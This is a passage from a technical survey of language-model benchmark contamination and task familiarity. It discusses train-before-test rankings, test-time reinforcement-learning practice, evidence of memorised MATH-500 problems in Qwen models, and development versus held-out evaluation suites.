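Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the same fine-tuned models to five harder benchmarks. Before the fine-tuning, newer models led on all five. Equal fine-tuning removed the lead on GPQA and MuSR and cut it by 40% on BIG-Bench Hard, to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. But it removed only 19% of the lead on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining leads were significant. They suggest that their practice data fitted these two tests poorly, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and the practice questions mostly had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.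 That drop is small, and newer models may simply be somewhat better at hard questions.

### What it does to rankings and to weak base models

After equal fine-tuning, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56 models, and one moved 21 places. On MMLU, the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

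Practice also lowered the scale at which base models began to beat guessing on MMLU. Without practice, they did so at about 10²² floating-point operations of pretraining, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. A base model that scores at chance on a multiple-choice test may therefore know a good deal of the material. This may apply to OPT, whose MMLU scores were close to chance before tuning.

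The researchers repeated the main comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. As before, newer models did much better than older ones at equal compute, but the difference disappeared after equal fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the gap was smaller than among base models, probably because instruction data usually includes some benchmark-style tasks. They think a gap still existed because developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat aimed to please human judges, while later developers also tuned for benchmark scores.

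This extension compares tuned models with one another. It doesn't report how much better each one did than its own base model after both had the same practice, which is the comparison that matters most for instruction tuning.

### Base and tuned versions after the same training

Let b and t be the scores of the base and tuned models as released, and b′ and t′ their scores after identical training on the test task. The measured gain splits into two parts:

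t − b = (t′ − b′) + [(b′ − b) − (t′ − t)]

The first part is the tuned model's lead after both models have practised equally. The bracketed part is how much more the base model gains from that practice than the tuned model does. If instruction tuning had only given the model a head start on the test task, the first part would be close to zero.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) took 61 base and tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, for 1,464 copies in all. They trained each copy on up to 50,000 examples, then tested it zero-shot on the same benchmark. They call this train-before-test. In OPT-IML's terms, it makes every test supervised for every model.

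Their main interest was whether different benchmarks rank the models alike. They measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released, meaning that about 76% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both. After training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Five solved examples in the prompt also increased agreement, but only to a τ of 0.61.

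Zhang and colleagues don't report the gap between base and tuned versions, but their rankings include 24 such pairs. On NQ-Open, a test in which models answer factual questions from memory, the two versions of a model were on average 12.2 places apart before the training and 4.6 after it. For example, the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 started 22 places behind its base model and ended one place behind.

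An overall ranking gives much the same result. Zhang and colleagues combined the 24 benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. When the 61 models are ranked by that score after training, the base and tuned versions are next to each other in 13 of the 24 pairs. The base version ranks higher in 17 pairs and the tuned version in 7.

So after equal practice, a tuned model usually does about as well as its base model, and if anything slightly worse. Rankings are a crude measure, though, and many of the differences between neighbours may be noise. It is also not very surprising that thousands of examples of a task would outweigh whatever instruction tuning had taught about it. The result is most relevant to models that someone will fine-tune anyway, where the instruction-tuned version seems to offer no general advantage as a starting point.

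Another result supports the view that the new rankings reflect pretraining and not just the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. The base models' ranking on this measure, taken before any fine-tuning, agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The agreement was much weaker for tuned models (τ = 0.51), because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

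Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from large models outscoring small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. Two models of that size would still rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks about a third of the time.

### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks, including most hard mathematical ones, have no suitable training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore had models practise on the test questions, without the answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

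In the method's first stage, the model practises on one question with a known answer and is rewarded for getting it right. This mainly teaches it what kind of response the test requires. In the second stage, it writes 32 responses to each test question and is rewarded for giving the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Wang and Heckel applied this two-stage practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other researchers had tuned from it to improve mathematical reasoning. In the published scores, the tuned models were ahead of the base model by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

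The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, were an important exception and kept a consistent lead. So tuning can add something that practising the test task doesn't bring out of the base model, at least when the tuning data contains reasoning the base model would rarely produce.

Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores in this comparison from other papers, so the scores need careful interpretation. The base model may have scored low for a reason other than lack of practice, such as an unsuitable prompt, just as OPT's scores varied with the prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template (fixed text that marks who is speaking) greatly lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement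 learning only returned it to the score it already had without the template.

Wang and Heckel also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and published the scores, again with the "before" figures from earlier papers.

| Test | Base model | Tuned model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6 → 40.5 | 50.0 → 46.3 | 49.4 | 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1 → 9.6 | 14.7 → 12.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

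A model that can reach 40% after this kind of practice evidently had more mathematical ability than its original score of 0.6% reflected. That score was most likely so low because the model's answers were unusable. By the formula above, equal practice removes 43.6 of the 49.4 points on MATH500, leaving 5.8.

Practice shouldn't normally lower scores, but the tuned model's scores fell, probably because the published and new scores were measured under different conditions, such as different limits on answer length. The drop slightly exaggerates how much the gap narrowed. But even if the tuned model had kept its score of 50.0 on MATH500, the gap would have been 9.5 points, far below 49.4.

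Models that practise on the test questions could also simply learn those questions. To rule this out, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, let models practise on 250 questions and compared their accuracy on both halves. Accuracy was almost the same, so the practice carried over to questions the models had not used.

A more basic weakness is that the second stage rewards agreement instead of correctness. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for a small Qwen model on a medical diagnosis test with four possible conditions, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%. With both stages, the method worked well on this test. For example, it raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, which is below chance, to 42.3%. The method is unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where two correct answers rarely match.

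### The choice of practice data

Whether equal practice makes a comparison fair depends on the data used for it. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points across collections. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than a point when they changed the single example used in the first stage.

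A difference of 16 points is as large as many of the gains that researchers want to explain, which is a serious problem for anyone who reports a single score after practice. The effect on comparisons between models is less clear. If a poor collection lowers the base and tuned scores equally, the gap between them doesn't change. Wang and Heckel varied the data for only one model, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. A more useful test would train a base model and its tuned version on each of the four collections and compare the four gaps.

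The amount of data may also matter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600 times as many mathematics examples, and the source of the practice presumably matters less once a model has had a great deal of it. Their method relies on this. Models that began with different amounts of practice still have different totals after the same extra practice, and that difference stops mattering only when further practice no longer helps. Older models caught up with newer ones on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that the training had reached this point on those benchmarks, but 1,000 examples may well be too few to reach it.

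Test-time practice also requires choosing settings. Wang and Heckel used learning rates in the second stage that differed by a factor of 100 between benchmarks, and they checked stability only across choices of example. But test-time practice is faster than fine-tuning on a large training set. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. Neither approach works for commercial models whose owners don't allow further training.

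### Signs that Qwen models memorised test questions

Another possible explanation for the Qwen results is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the test problems and their solutions, and practice simply helped it recall them.

Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word.

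| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only this first part, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure was 2%. Mathematical skill doesn't let a model answer a question when it has only the first part, so this is very strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. The result is consistent with the signs of memorised answers that Lan and colleagues found in a Qwen2.5-Math model.

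Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. To judge how much memorization contributes to that score, Wu and colleagues reproduced the result and found that random rewards did little for Llama or even made it worse. They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which could not have been in any model's training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

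They trace this to the training algorithm, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen outputs that the model already produces with high probability. On MATH-500, these would often be memorised answers.

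The argument is plausible, but the new problems are a poor match for MATH-500. Long sums with decimal answers require careful calculation, while competition problems often depend on finding the right idea. Random rewards might fail on the sums because of this difference, not because the sums are new. New competition problems of similar difficulty would have been a better control.

Wang and Heckel's method rewards the most common answer, which also strengthens answers the model was already likely to give, so it could bring out memorised answers in the same way. The tuned models started from the same base model and presumably inherited the same memorised answers. If so, the disappearing gap shows that the tuning added little on these particular problems, but not that the base model would reason equally well on new ones.

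The Llama results are the best reply to this objection, because the gap narrowed there too and Wu and colleagues found little sign of memorisation in a related Llama model. They are not conclusive, because the base model in that comparison is labelled "NuminaQA", which suggests it had already had further training on mathematical questions and answers. Repeating the comparison on problems published after all the models were released would settle the matter much more directly.

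### What a user gets, and what training can bring out

Someone who downloads a model and types in a request gets the performance measured by t or b, the score without practice. For that person, the 49-point gap between the Llama models was real, even though the base model could have reached 40% if someone had first trained it on the test task.

In the first version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) supported making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they present it as a complement to ordinary testing, which remains the right way to judge a model that people will use as it is. Testing after equal practice measures what they call a model's potential, which matters most to developers choosing a model to adapt.

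Testing after equal practice can't show whether instruction tuning helps with unfamiliar kinds of task, because the practice makes the test task familiar to every model. Even if the tuned and base models then score the same, the tuned model may have generalised well before the practice. The base model may have learned from the practice examples to do what the tuned model could already do from instructions.

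Zero-shot comparisons therefore still lack a clean baseline. When a base model has practised the test task during pretraining, the measured gain will tend to understate how much instruction tuning would help a model without such practice. This may partly explain why Munjal and colleagues found that some recent base models do about as well as their tuned versions. A small gain for a 2025 model and a large one for OPT-IML could reflect the same kind of tuning applied to very different base models.

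The cleanest solution is to start from a base model such as Pythia, whose published pretraining data contains little instruction-like text, and to control all later training. But Pythia is old and weak, so results for it may not apply to current models.

A less demanding compromise would be to equalise only the answer format. Practice on other multiple-choice questions was enough to remove the newer models' advantage on HellaSwag. Researchers could give a base model and its tuned version the same multiple-choice practice on unrelated subjects, excluding anything resembling the tested category, and then compare them. If the tuned model still scored higher, the difference would be hard to attribute to format. The category would also remain held out from the added practice, though not necessarily from pretraining.

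## Tests written after training and suites kept out of development

Searching the training data and giving every model equal practice both deal with exposure that may already have happened. Evaluators can try to prevent exposure by using questions that were still unpublished when the developers collected the training data, and developers can set some tests aside until the model is finished. Both precautions make a score more trustworthy, but the model may still have had a lot of practice at that kind of task.

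### New questions, familiar tasks

GSM1K, the newer arithmetic test that Lan and colleagues used as a clean benchmark, is an early example from 2024. Its creators matched it to GSM8K in style and difficulty, so a model that did much worse on GSM1K than on GSM8K had probably memorised some GSM8K problems.

As with GPQA, new questions rule out answers copied from the training data, but the model may still have been trained on the same kind of task. A new question can therefore belong to any of the three settings, depending on what the tuning data contained.

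AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has new questions every year. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, the web text in their pretraining data ends in December 2024, before the 2025 competition. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models from this family, which scored 74.2% and 80.0% on the 2024 problems and 69.1% and 78.8% on the 2025 ones. These drops are small, since each year's competition has only 30 problems. Unless a later training stage used newer data, the models can't have memorised the 2025 answers. But the task is still very familiar, because the competition has kept its format for decades and past problems with worked solutions are all over the web.

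Evaluators can also generate new questions. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2024 study that replaced GSM8K's fixed questions with many controlled variants. The larger Olmo 3 base model scores 80.6% on GSM8K and 61.2% on GSM Symbolic, a test of this type. Memorised questions could explain part of the gap, but some variants may be harder than the originals.

A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a test item is new. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) tests whether models can write the code that reproduces a technical drawing, and all 1,095 test items come from 2026 records. But a record's date shows only when someone posted the drawing, and a 2026 paper can reuse an old figure. The items also come from the same kinds of source as an established dataset of such drawings, so for a model tuned on that dataset, the test is in the supervised setting, with unusually good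 protection against copying.

### Unpublished physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, as far as they know, nobody had published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are hard to guess. With web search and tools for running code, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3. In several cases its answer differed from the expert's and turned out to be right. Without web search, it answered 46 correctly.

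Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks. But a few leaked answers would not explain a score this high, so the result is strong evidence that the model can do difficult calculations it has not seen before.

Results on these problems are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task, because the problems apply known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. One problem, for example, requires a result in four-dimensional spacetime that a published paper worked out in five. A solver has to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Most models did about as well without web search as with it, which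 Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

Whole research projects are much harder for the same models. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 projects that physicists had built from their own research. The agents had to search the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 46 of 168 runs (27%). GPT-6 Astra, with the same software and effort setting as in *TheoPhysEval*, passed in 23%. Agents had to pass numerical checks and satisfy a reviewing model, but even on the numerical checks alone, Astra passed in only 39% of runs. When physicists read the failed runs from a slightly lower effort setting, they found careless reasoning in 48% of them and poor physical intuition in 34%. Gaps in physics knowledge were less common.

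This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the projects are also far longer and give models more chances to fail. Better protection against copying can't explain the lower scores either, since 18 of the 56 projects are based on published papers. Comparing pass rates on those 18 with the other 38 would show whether publication helped the models.

### How repeated choices fit a model to a test

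A developer can fit a model to a test without training on any of it. Suppose someone makes 20 versions of a model with different tuning mixtures, and every version would score exactly 50% on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of k versions will score, on average,

E[best] = μ + σ m_k

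Here μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation and m_k is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 versions, m_k is about 1.87, so the winner's expected score is 54.7%. On a second test, the same version would score 50% on average. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong.

Repeated choices can also produce a real improvement that is confined to one test. IFEval checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of constraint that a program can verify. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the open models whose tuning data came up earlier, uses IFEval as a development benchmark. To check for overfitting, the developers wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Adding synthetic "persona" data to the tuning mixture raised the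 IFEval score from 53.6% to 72.8%, but the IFEval-OOD score fell from 18.0% to 17.6%. The 19-point rise is far too large to be luck, so the model had learned to obey the constraints in IFEval, or ones very like them. Without the second test, this would have looked like a general improvement in following instructions.

Iyer and colleagues chose OPT-IML's data mixture using 35 validation tasks. None of these were entailment tasks, so the researchers could not fit the mixture directly to entailment scores. They used MMLU for both validation and testing, though with different questions, so their choices could still have favoured its format.

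### Development and unseen suites in open models

Several open projects now split their benchmarks into a development suite, which they use to make choices, and an unseen or held-out suite, which they use to check the result. The table shows average scores after supervised fine-tuning (the instruction-tuning stage) and after the later stages, which train the model on preferences and on rewards for correct answers.

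| Model | Development suite | Gain | Unseen suite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 64.9 → 68.8 | 3.9 | 29.9 → 32.4 | 2.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.1 → 80.7 | 2.6 | 41.0 → 44.4 | 3.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 47.3 → 55.0 | 7.7 | 48.2 → 51.7 | 3.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 52.2 → 61.2 | 9.0 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 3.2 |

The suites differ in difficulty, so only the gains are worth comparing. Tülu 3's gains are similar overall but differ in mathematics, where the smaller model gained 12.2 points on MATH, a development benchmark, and 3.1 on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics test. The developers accept that they overfitted to MATH to some extent and mainly blame formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models also used LaTeX on the unseen test, where it interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracts the answers.

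The larger gap for Apertus 1.5 comes mostly from differences in what the suites test. The 37 development benchmarks include chat quality, tool use and agreement with a published charter of values, all of which improved greatly in the later stages. The six held-out benchmarks cover only knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual questions. On the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list in their main comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model gained an average of 5.2 points in the development suite and 5.4 in the held-out suite. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 and 4.3. These results show little sign of overfitting in the smaller model and perhaps some in the larger, but the averages cover only five development benchmarks and three held-out ones. One of the six held-out tests, GSM8K-Platinum, is also a corrected version of GSM8K, which is in the development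 suite, so it is hardly an independent check. *Apertus* (2025), which describes the previous generation, likewise reports that comparisons between models were similar on both suites.

A benchmark can be held out of development even when the model has been trained on very similar questions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, calls on all developers to declare which benchmarks they used in development and which they held out, and it counts GSM8K among its own four held-out benchmarks. But GSM8K's training questions were in the data for the last stage of pretraining, which makes it a supervised test in OPT-IML's terms. The developers also used 200 of its 1,319 test questions to help choose that data. They disclose both facts and report scores only on the other 1,119 questions.

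The GSM8K results also look like those of a development benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scores 11 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K but slightly lower on the other three held-out benchmarks. Llama's developers may have used GSM8K too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Olmo 3's developers held out four benchmarks and ran none of them on the model before release. But they used the development suite heavily. To choose the pretraining mixture, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted equations to predict each mixture's results on that suite, and searched for the one with the best predicted average.

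Olmo 3's lead over Marin, another open base model, is much smaller on the held-out mathematics test than on the development ones. It falls from 12.6 points to 2.9 at 32 billion parameters, and from 15.1 to 3.5 at the smaller size. Its lead in programming holds up better, falling from 8.9 points to 4.5 for the larger model and rising from 9.3 to 11.3 for the smaller.

Overfitting may explain the weaker mathematics result, but a single held-out test per skill can't establish that. A third open model, Gaperon 8B, scores 16.9 on the development mathematics tests, far below the smaller Olmo 3's 54.7, but on the held-out test it scores 34.1 to Olmo 3's 23.7. Either the held-out test measures something rather different from the development tests, or Gaperon had been trained for it.

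### Designing held-out tasks for agents

Some agents learn by working through training tasks and writing notes for later use. How much we can learn from their test scores depends on how the test tasks are related to the training tasks. If the test tasks are near copies, an agent can improve just by reusing a template. If they are unrelated, there is no reason to expect improvement, so a lack of it doesn't show whether the agent failed to learn or had nothing useful to learn.

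In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) planned this relation in advance. Their benchmark has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five training tasks and five test tasks in one simulated environment. They break each workflow into small rules that a model can't have learned elsewhere, such as which sponsors a particular company puts first. Each training task involves some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task might require a priority rule and a blacklist rule together when no training task did. This is closest to OPT-IML's supervised setting, but the new combinations make it harder to succeed by copying a whole solution.

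All four agents improved when they could study the training tasks with correct answers. The gains ranged from 5.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview to 16.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, which rose from 50.6% to 67.1%. A model given all the rules as well as the training answers scored 91.6%, so the agents evidently missed or misapplied many of the rules.

The benchmark's design partly determines the size of these gains. Zhou and colleagues accepted a group only if a trial agent scored roughly 40% to 60% without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points with it, and stayed below 80%. They revised any group that failed until it met these criteria. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.5, which gained an average of 15.1 points in the final results, within the required range. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing agents or kinds of feedback than to estimating how much agents learn from experience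 in general.

Zhou and colleagues also tested notes from one business area in another, using one group each from customer management, resource planning and finance. Notes based on correct answers lowered the score in five of six cases, by up to 5.0 points. Notes based on the agent's own attempts and their scores raised it in three of six, by up to 6.5 points, and never lowered it by more than 1.0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that learning from correct answers overfits more. That is plausible, but each result rests on five test tasks. The rules in the notes are also designed for one business, so little should carry over to another. We therefore learn almost nothing when the notes fail to help, although a clear loss would suggest that the agent applied rules where they didn't belong.

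Many agent benchmarks split their tasks at random. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants in transit kiosks, does this within each transit system but also measures how similar the held-out cases are to the training cases. Of the 149 held-out cases that allow the comparison, 59 had no structural match in the training set. The median case had one match, and the tenth of cases with the most matches had about 31 or more each. Scoring the 59 cases separately would show how much of a tuned model's gain depends on familiar templates.

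### What a report should disclose

To place a result in one of the three settings, and to judge how far to trust it, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model tested, and the base model it came from
- every dataset used in tuning, its category and which parts of it the developers used
- any instruction data or benchmark training data in pretraining
- which categories the developers kept out entirely, and how they assigned datasets to categories
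- the latest date of the data in each training stage, and when the test items were first public
- which decisions each test influenced, including the choice of prompts
- how the developers searched for overlap, and what they found

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, is unusually clear about the role each test set played in development. It lists whether the results influenced the design of the training data or the selection of a model, or whether the set was held out. The developers stored one set of 100 prompts in their repository only as hashes, codes that identify a text without revealing it, and showed it to no model until they had frozen the final version. This set's role is clear, though it is a small test.

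For closed models, most of the information on the list is unavailable. Xu and colleagues point out that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest models with downloadable weights typically come without their training data. An outsider can often establish that a test item is new, but not whether the model was trained on the task or whether its developers used the benchmark to make decisions. Tülu 3's developers therefore decline to draw clear conclusions about models whose tuning data is unpublished. Usually the base model isn't public either, so outsiders can't measure the gain from instruction tuning.

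GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 show what the model can do, but there isn't enough public information to tell which of the three settings they belong to. Its developers could largely answer this question without releasing any data by publishing which categories of task they used in training, which they left out, and the relevant dates. Outsiders would have to trust the list, but they would know what a high score was supposed to show.
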